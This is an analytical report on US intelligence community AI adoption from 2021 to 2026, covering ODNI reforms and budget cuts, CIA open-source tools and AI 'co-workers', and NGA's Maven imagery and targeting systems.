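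ODNI's 2024 roadmap also addressed the Commission's concern about over-cautious approval, which the Senior Risk Management Council was meant to handle. The roadmap included an initiative to modernize risk management so that agencies would get "the right IT at the right time". This initiative was part of a general reform of security practice led by the chief information officer. Such a reform could speed up routine approvals, but it is less clear who would settle the dispute if an analyst urgently needed a tool and a security officer refused it.

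AI policy was moving more slowly. ODNI said in March 2026 that it was still developing policies and standards to speed up AI adoption for cybersecurity and other critical technology. *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* (Host, 2026) described the work as still under way in August, more than three and a half years after Congress had made AI policy the DNI's job. In the meantime, the agencies had some rules, including interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as chatbots. But they were buying and using AI before ODNI, which was responsible for common standards, had finished its new framework.

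### A smaller ODNI

While Congress gave ODNI these tasks, it also cut back the office. In the act for fiscal year 2026, it told the DNI to propose a target staffing level within 120 days. It closed ODNI's National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, leaving an official chosen by the DNI to oversee its work, and ended the Office of Engagement. It also repealed the DNI's power to create new national intelligence centers and move staff from other agencies into them, which reduced ODNI's authority over the agencies when the Commission had wanted to increase it.

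The Senate Intelligence Committee had wanted to go further. Its 2025 bill would have abolished the IC's chief data officer and the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, both of which helped bring new technology into the agencies. The final act left out these repeals, but the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposed them again. Under section 6721, the chief data officer has to contribute to the DNI's yearly AI report, describing how well the agencies have organized their data. Another official could do this, but AI projects depend heavily on shared data, and only the chief data officer works full-time on organizing it across the community.

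The cuts continued in July 2026, when ODNI announced a 30 percent reduction in staff. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate committee proposed $568 million for the public part of ODNI's account, 16 percent less than the roughly $679 million authorized for 2026. The account also has a classified part, so the change in ODNI's total budget may be larger or smaller.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes several new AI tasks that the same Senate bill would give ODNI. The community's chief AI officer would review how agencies label intelligence that AI has written or changed, and whether they properly control access to information by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The DNI would issue guidance on agents, review the use of AI in choosing targets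 for lethal strikes, and tell Congress about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May 2026.

A smaller office could do this well, especially if it drops work that the agencies already do themselves. Critics have long argued that ODNI has too many layers. But testing standards, audits of access controls and reviews of targeting all require technical specialists. The government finds these people hard to recruit, and ODNI can easily lose them in a general staff cut.

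In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the new DNI, to lead a federal AI task force (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force," will coordinate the government's engagement with AI (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Clayton may now have the influence to get agencies to cooperate on AI, but he also has less time for the IC's own systems. The 2005 commission on weapons intelligence raised a similar concern about the DNI's many duties.

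### A technology fund that Congress left out

The Senate's 2025 bill included an Intelligence Community Technology Bridge Fund, similar to the fund for promising AI projects that the Commission recommended in October 2020. The Bridge Fund was meant for products that had been shown to meet an intelligence need but had not reached production. At that stage a company may have spent its research grant and still be a year or more from a contract, and many small companies can't wait that long.

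The DNI could have used the fund for grants, purchases, or equity payments, which give the government a stake in a company. These options appear in Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Intelligence Community Technology Bridge Fund*, a summary of a separate bill for the same fund. Small businesses and companies that don't normally work for the Defense Department would have had priority. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the Senate bill authorized $75 million for fiscal year 2026 and for each year after that, but the fund could never hold more than $75 million.

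This was less than 0.1 percent of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for the National Intelligence Program that year. Unlike the Commission's fund, it covered any technology, not only AI. Congress left it out of the final act, and the Senate committee did not include it in its bill for fiscal year 2027.

Congress had already given the DNI other ways to do the same job. In the 2022 act, it authorized $75 million for research agreements outside the normal purchasing rules and set up a pilot program to move promising prototypes into production. In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture capital company, also invests in technology that the agencies might use. Host describes a Politico report that ODNI had completed a plan to take over the CIA's oversight of the company. Supporters think this would make In-Q-Tel serve the whole intelligence community, while opponents prefer to leave oversight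 with the CIA. The plan would give ODNI more influence over which technologies receive investment, which is part of what the Commission wanted, but through an existing company.

### What the classified budget hides

The Commission's request for IT money, starting with $1 billion in fiscal year 2022, is much harder to follow. Each year Congress details its intelligence spending in a classified schedule that has the force of law. The President and the congressional committees that handle intelligence spending can see the schedule. The public sees only the total for the National Intelligence Program and a few small accounts, which don't show how much of the $1 billion, if any, Congress provided.

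The total is little help in tracing the IT money. For both 2026 and 2027, the administration requested $5.4 billion more than Congress had appropriated for 2024. That increase could include $1 billion for IT, but it could equally have gone to satellites, salaries or inflation. The public part of ODNI's own account is no more useful, because at $679 million it is smaller than the amount the Commission requested for the first year of IT spending.

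The best public sign of major spending came in March 2026, when ODNI described its program as the largest technology investment in the IC's history. ODNI listed modernized networks and data centers among the results, the kind of things the Commission wanted to fund, but gave no total. It also claimed that sharing classified commercial data centers with the Defense Department had halved costs and would save hundreds of millions of dollars. Without the original cost or the period the savings cover, outsiders can't check this claim or compare it with the Commission's figure.

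Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed budget would help foreign governments work out what the agencies can do. A single annual figure for common IT would reveal much less, and would show whether Congress had funded the infrastructure that nearly everything else in Chapter 5 depended on.

### Faster clearances, but unreliable numbers

The Commission had worried that security clearances for new staff were too slow. By August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee had reported that they were coming through faster, but it did not say how many days they took.

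A simple comparison of Top Secret processing times in 2021 and 2026 could mislead. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found significant problems with the reliability of the data agencies send ODNI on how long clearances take and how many investigations they finish. The Senate committee shared GAO's concern that ODNI had not given agencies adequate guidance on checking their figures and did not check them properly itself. An average can also improve without clearances getting faster, for instance if an agency starts counting later or leaves out its hardest cases.

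The same weakness makes it hard to judge whether agencies now accept each other's clearances. The committee said better data were vital for finding where cases get stuck and where reciprocity fails. It wanted ODNI to create a process for assessing the data, and each agency to have a senior official responsible for their quality.

In the act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also asked the DNI to consider restoring access, without a new investigation, for people who had left an intelligence agency within the past five years. They would have to certify that nothing relevant had changed since their last investigation and pass a records check. This could help the agencies rehire engineers who had left for industry, but it would not help specialists who had never held a clearance, the group the Commission most wanted to attract.

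The Commission proposed an AI-enabled method of granting clearances. The committee's 2026 report made a loosely similar suggestion, encouraging agencies to evaluate "voice-based risk assessment tools", which might reduce backlogs by helping investigators screen people. The committee conceded that such tools might not suit every agency, but offered no evidence of their accuracy. Before any agency relies on one, it should find out how often the tool flags honest people and how often it misses dishonest ones. Very few applicants are spies, so even with a small error rate, most of the people the tool flagged would probably be innocent.

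## What the CIA and NGA built, and the use of open sources, 2021 to 2026

The CIA and the NGA had begun much of their AI work before the Commission reported. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, and the NGA later took over a large part of it. The CIA had put its AI, data, cyber and open-source staff into one Directorate of Digital Innovation in October 2015, according to CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024). The Commission's ideas are easier to see in how agencies organized open-source work, though even there it is hard to show that the Commission caused this.

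### A strategy for open sources

The CIA's director manages open-source intelligence for the intelligence community and delegates the daily work to the head of the Open Source Enterprise. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages it within the Defense Department, and an open-source executive at ODNI works with both on policy and funding requests. ODNI's *The INT of First Resort* (2024), the community's open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026, calls this arrangement a "federated approach". The Commission had used the same phrase in October 2020.

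The strategy has four aims. The first is for agencies to coordinate their data purchases and list their data in a central catalog, so that no two pay for the same data. The second is to manage collection together, using a new system that shows every agency's requests. CSIS had complained in 2021 that agencies turned to satellites and spies by reflex, and ODNI wanted to stop them from using their most sensitive methods on questions that public information could answer. The third aim is to adopt new tools faster, partly by testing them on unclassified systems, and the fourth is to train staff to common standards.

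The Record's *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details* noted how little the agencies had disclosed in the strategy's six pages. The public text has no budget or deadlines, because ODNI left milestones and measures to a separate action plan. Outsiders therefore have little to check as the strategy's last year ends.

The Commission had asked for both shared purchasing and a federated structure. But ODNI does not mention the Commission in the strategy, and others were also pressing for better open-source work at the time, so the Commission was probably one influence among several.

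### Osiris

The CIA's main AI tool for open sources is Osiris, which uses large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. According to The Cipher Brief, Osiris summarizes large volumes of open-source material, and analysts can then ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. For instance, an analyst worried about a coup might read a summary of the day's local broadcasts and ask which stations had mentioned troop movements.

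The answer is useful only if the analyst can check it against the original broadcasts, because a language model can merge two reports or invent a detail. ODNI listed inaccuracies and hallucinations as risks in its strategy, and wanted open-source staff to lead the intelligence community in working out how to use generative AI safely.

SC Media reported that by March 2024 the CIA had introduced a tool that used technology similar to ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, twenty months after the Commission's final report. The Commission had called for AI analysis of open sources, but the sudden availability of good commercial models was probably a bigger reason for the tool.

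In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI discovered that hackers had broken into an unclassified system for open-source analysis. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) does not name the system but quotes a source who said the exposure was limited and involved no classified information. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the raw material in such systems is not secret, but that an adversary could learn a lot from what analysts search for.

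An analyst's questions can be more sensitive than the articles they are about, and a full question typed into a chatbot usually reveals more than a few search terms. Unclassified systems are also hard to isolate because they need a connection to the public internet. Both problems complicate ODNI's view that these systems carry fewer risks and are therefore good places to test new tools.

### Should open sources have their own agency?

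The Commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), thought coordination was not enough. In *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* (January 2025), it urged the incoming Trump administration to move the Open Source Enterprise from the CIA to the DNI, add at least 100 staff and rename it the National Open Source Center. The center would fall short of the independent agency that Zegart and Morell had wanted, but its director would report directly to the DNI.

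The center would set common standards for storing and sharing data, which would make it easier to use AI on all of it. Other agencies would have to buy their open-source data through the center. It would also do most of the daily collection on subjects that secret sources rarely cover, such as the politics of small countries, leaving spies and satellites free for harder targets.

There are good reasons to leave open-source work where it is. Open sources often help other kinds of collection. For example, the NGA can use a ship's public tracking signal to decide where to point a satellite. Staff in a separate center might know less about what their colleagues need. In *Open Source*, published in the CIA's journal, Favere (2024) noted that the Army, the State Department and the NGA had each set up their own open-source work. A compulsory central buyer could slow all of them down.

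Moving the Open Source Enterprise again might not settle much either. CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* notes that it has moved repeatedly between the CIA and ODNI. It belonged to the DNI until 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015), so SCSP was proposing to restore something close to that arrangement.

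SCSP makes a stronger case for buying data together than for moving people. ODNI's catalog could achieve much of the saving without a new center if agencies use it. A new center has also become less likely since SCSP wrote, because Congress has repealed the DNI's power to create national intelligence centers and ODNI has cut its staff.

The agencies have also reorganized their open-source offices. Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026) reported in February that DIA had merged its open-source center with the unit that exploits captured media. In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe announced that the agency's digital directorate no longer had open-source duties, but did not say who had taken them over.

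### Buying data about people

Commercial data can include records of where someone's phone has been. Police in the United States generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar records from data brokers. Critics object that this lets the government avoid the warrant requirement. AI strengthens the objection because software can turn a list of phone locations without names into a file on a particular person by matching where a phone is each night with a list of addresses.

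ODNI's policy is to regulate the purchases rather than stop them. In the 2024 strategy, it told agencies to apply the DNI's framework for commercially available information, consider whether each use was ethical and appropriate, and protect Americans' privacy. It also required them to record public and commercial data in the central catalog, which ODNI said would increase transparency.

But ODNI also wanted the "broadest possible sharing" of data across the community. If one agency buys location records to find a foreign spy, 17 other organizations with different purposes may learn of them through the catalog. The catalog could also help an auditor find out who holds such records and why. Its effect on privacy therefore depends on who can see it and how strictly agencies control access to the data it lists. In its intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026, the House Intelligence Committee proposed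 quarterly briefings on purchases of commercial data.

### AI "co-workers" at the CIA

Ratcliffe ranked emerging technology alongside China as the CIA's top priority when he became director in 2025. That October he moved the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs the agency's hacking operations, out of the digital directorate and made it a separate mission center, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*. He then turned the rest of the directorate into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure.

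Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, described a "data sprint" to standardize data across the agency and train officers to use its new capabilities. The Commission's definition of "AI-ready" includes both. In June 2026, about 18 months after the start of the Commission's target year, he described the work as still under way.

His deputy, Michael Ellis, had described the CIA's plans more fully at an SCSP event on 9 April 2026. He said that within a couple of years the agency would build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms. They would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to review. He also said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

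The CIA's actual work with AI by then was more modest. It had tested about 300 AI projects in 2025, for tasks such as translation and processing large data sets, and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The number of projects is a poor measure of how many officers use AI every day, since a test may involve only a few people and end after a month.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, while Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an attendee's blog post, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If so, the report may have been a write-up of information from a source rather than a finished assessment, which would make it a smaller step.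 It also matters whether anyone checked the report before it reached a reader, but these accounts do not establish that.

Ellis promised that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", according to Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). He also said the AI co-workers would not do analysts' thinking for them. That is hard to reconcile with having the co-workers draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. An analyst who starts from a fluent draft may correct its wording and never consider a different conclusion. If the same model then checks the draft against tradecraft standards, it may well miss its own mistakes. Analysts were already experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI's contributions, which at least suggests the agency had noticed the problem.

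The CIA will also depend on the companies that supply its AI models. Ellis said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and he wanted several suppliers. He named no company, but the Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Having several suppliers protects the CIA if one withdraws, but the agency has to test each model separately, because a prompt that works well on one may fail on another.

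### How Maven finds an object and passes it on

The name "Maven" now covers two connected systems. NGA Maven consists of computer vision models that recognize objects in images and video, and the detections those models produce. The Maven Smart System is software from the company Palantir that combines those detections with other information on a shared map. The Pentagon began to divide Project Maven among several offices around 2022, and the NGA took over the imagery work in January 2023. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reported that NGA Maven became a program of record, an established program rather than an experiment, on 7 November 2023.

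When a satellite photographs a road, a model can scan the image, mark an object that looks like a missile launcher and estimate its location. The NGA can send the detection as an alert to an analyst, who can compare it with earlier pictures of the road. The agency also feeds detections into other military software. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes plans to turn more of its analysts' observations into labels for training better models.

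In the Maven Smart System, a military user can select a detection and move it into a targeting workflow. The software proposes courses of action and suitable weapons, and the user chooses one and acts on it without leaving the system. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated these steps publicly in March 2026.

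Neither Stanley's demonstration nor the NGA's description makes clear whether an analyst must confirm a detection before a commander sees it. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products in imagery intelligence already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. This is close to the machine-first process that the Commission wanted, although Maven was moving toward such a process before the Commission existed.

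On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's AI office to take over running the Maven Smart System from the NGA by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, as saying that in theory nothing would change for the NGA's own Maven. But if another office controls the software through which commanders use the NGA's models, the NGA may find it harder to learn when a detection was wrong.

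### Accrediting the models

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the NGA started a pilot program in August 2024 to accredit computer vision models. Reviewers examine how a developer built and tested a model and how robust those procedures are. The agency also created a course on responsible AI for people who write or use such software.

In May 2025 the NGA was still building on the program, its first attempt at community-wide criteria, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reported that a year later the agency invited companies to put their models through a 90-day process, and that passing might give them an advantage in competing for contracts.

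Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust a developer's methods, and one agency could use another's results, as with shared security approvals. It is weaker evidence of how a model will perform in a particular war, because even a carefully tested model can fail when snow covers the ground or an enemy changes its camouflage. Users also need to know how often the model's detections are wrong in the field.

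### Many users, few error rates

Maven had more than 20,000 active users across more than 35 software tools in May 2025, four times as many users as in March 2024. The NGA's entire staff was just over 15,000, so many of these users must work elsewhere. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

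The growth slowed Maven down in 2024 because the system was still running on the computing power it had in 2017, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, in remarks reported by ExecutiveGov. The agency later bought more computing power. The slowdown supports the Commission's emphasis on infrastructure, since good models were of limited use while people had to wait for them.

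Evidence on speed comes mostly from exercises. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Whitworth as saying that one unit had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. He also said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one every 3.6 seconds, so ten people sharing the work equally would each have 36 seconds per decision. This leaves little time to question what the software has found.

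The public evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The NGA mentions improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection", but gives no error rates. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in civilian deaths after the military adopted AI does not prove that AI caused it, because the number and location of strikes also change. But the people claiming greater accuracy have the data, and they should bear the burden of proof.

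Published spending figures cover only parts of the program. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The contract pays for Palantir's software rather than the NGA's models. The NGA separately planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling data, probably over several years.

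Auditors have not publicly supplied the missing information. The NGA's inspector general published 10 audits and evaluations in the six months covered by NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Those highlighted in the report's introduction dealt with fixing software vulnerabilities, executive orders, classification and a construction project.

### Faster for images than for spies

Agencies have adopted AI fastest for imagery, intercepts and open sources, where data are plentiful and results are easier to check. The National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so its analysts can concentrate on a small fraction of millions of communications. According to The Cipher Brief, open-source work has made the most progress, partly because its material is unclassified.

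The change is incomplete even at the NGA. In May 2026 its new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, was still finalizing a plan to become an "AI first" organization, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

Human spying offers far less to learn from. An agency may have only a few sources on an important subject, and it can take years to discover that one of them was lying. A mistake can also get someone killed. Ratcliffe wants more officers to become as comfortable with code as with handling sources, but he described this as a goal the agency had yet to reach. Finished analysis is also slow to change because, although AI can draft it quickly, there is often no quick way to tell whether a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions was right.

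SCSP was more alarmed, warning in its January 2025 memo that the agencies were "in serious danger of becoming irrelevant" to policymakers, who could get timely and insightful analysis from open sources. It said the agencies were adopting AI too slowly and losing ground to their counterparts in China and Israel. SCSP exists to promote faster adoption, though, and outsiders cannot easily check how well those counterparts use AI. Maven's growth also makes the warning look exaggerated for imagery. The warning is more convincing for finished analysis, where policymakers can compare an agency's report with an answer they get from a commercial model in a minute.

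SCSP blamed "self-imposed red tape" above all, and Ratcliffe has since confirmed much of this for the CIA. He said that before he arrived, it could take up to 24 months to buy a new technology for the whole agency and at least nine more to assess its security. He now wants to complete most purchases within six months, and counted nearly 400 purchases in half a year. Despite the old delays, the CIA introduced its ChatGPT-like tool for open sources within about 16 months of ChatGPT's release.
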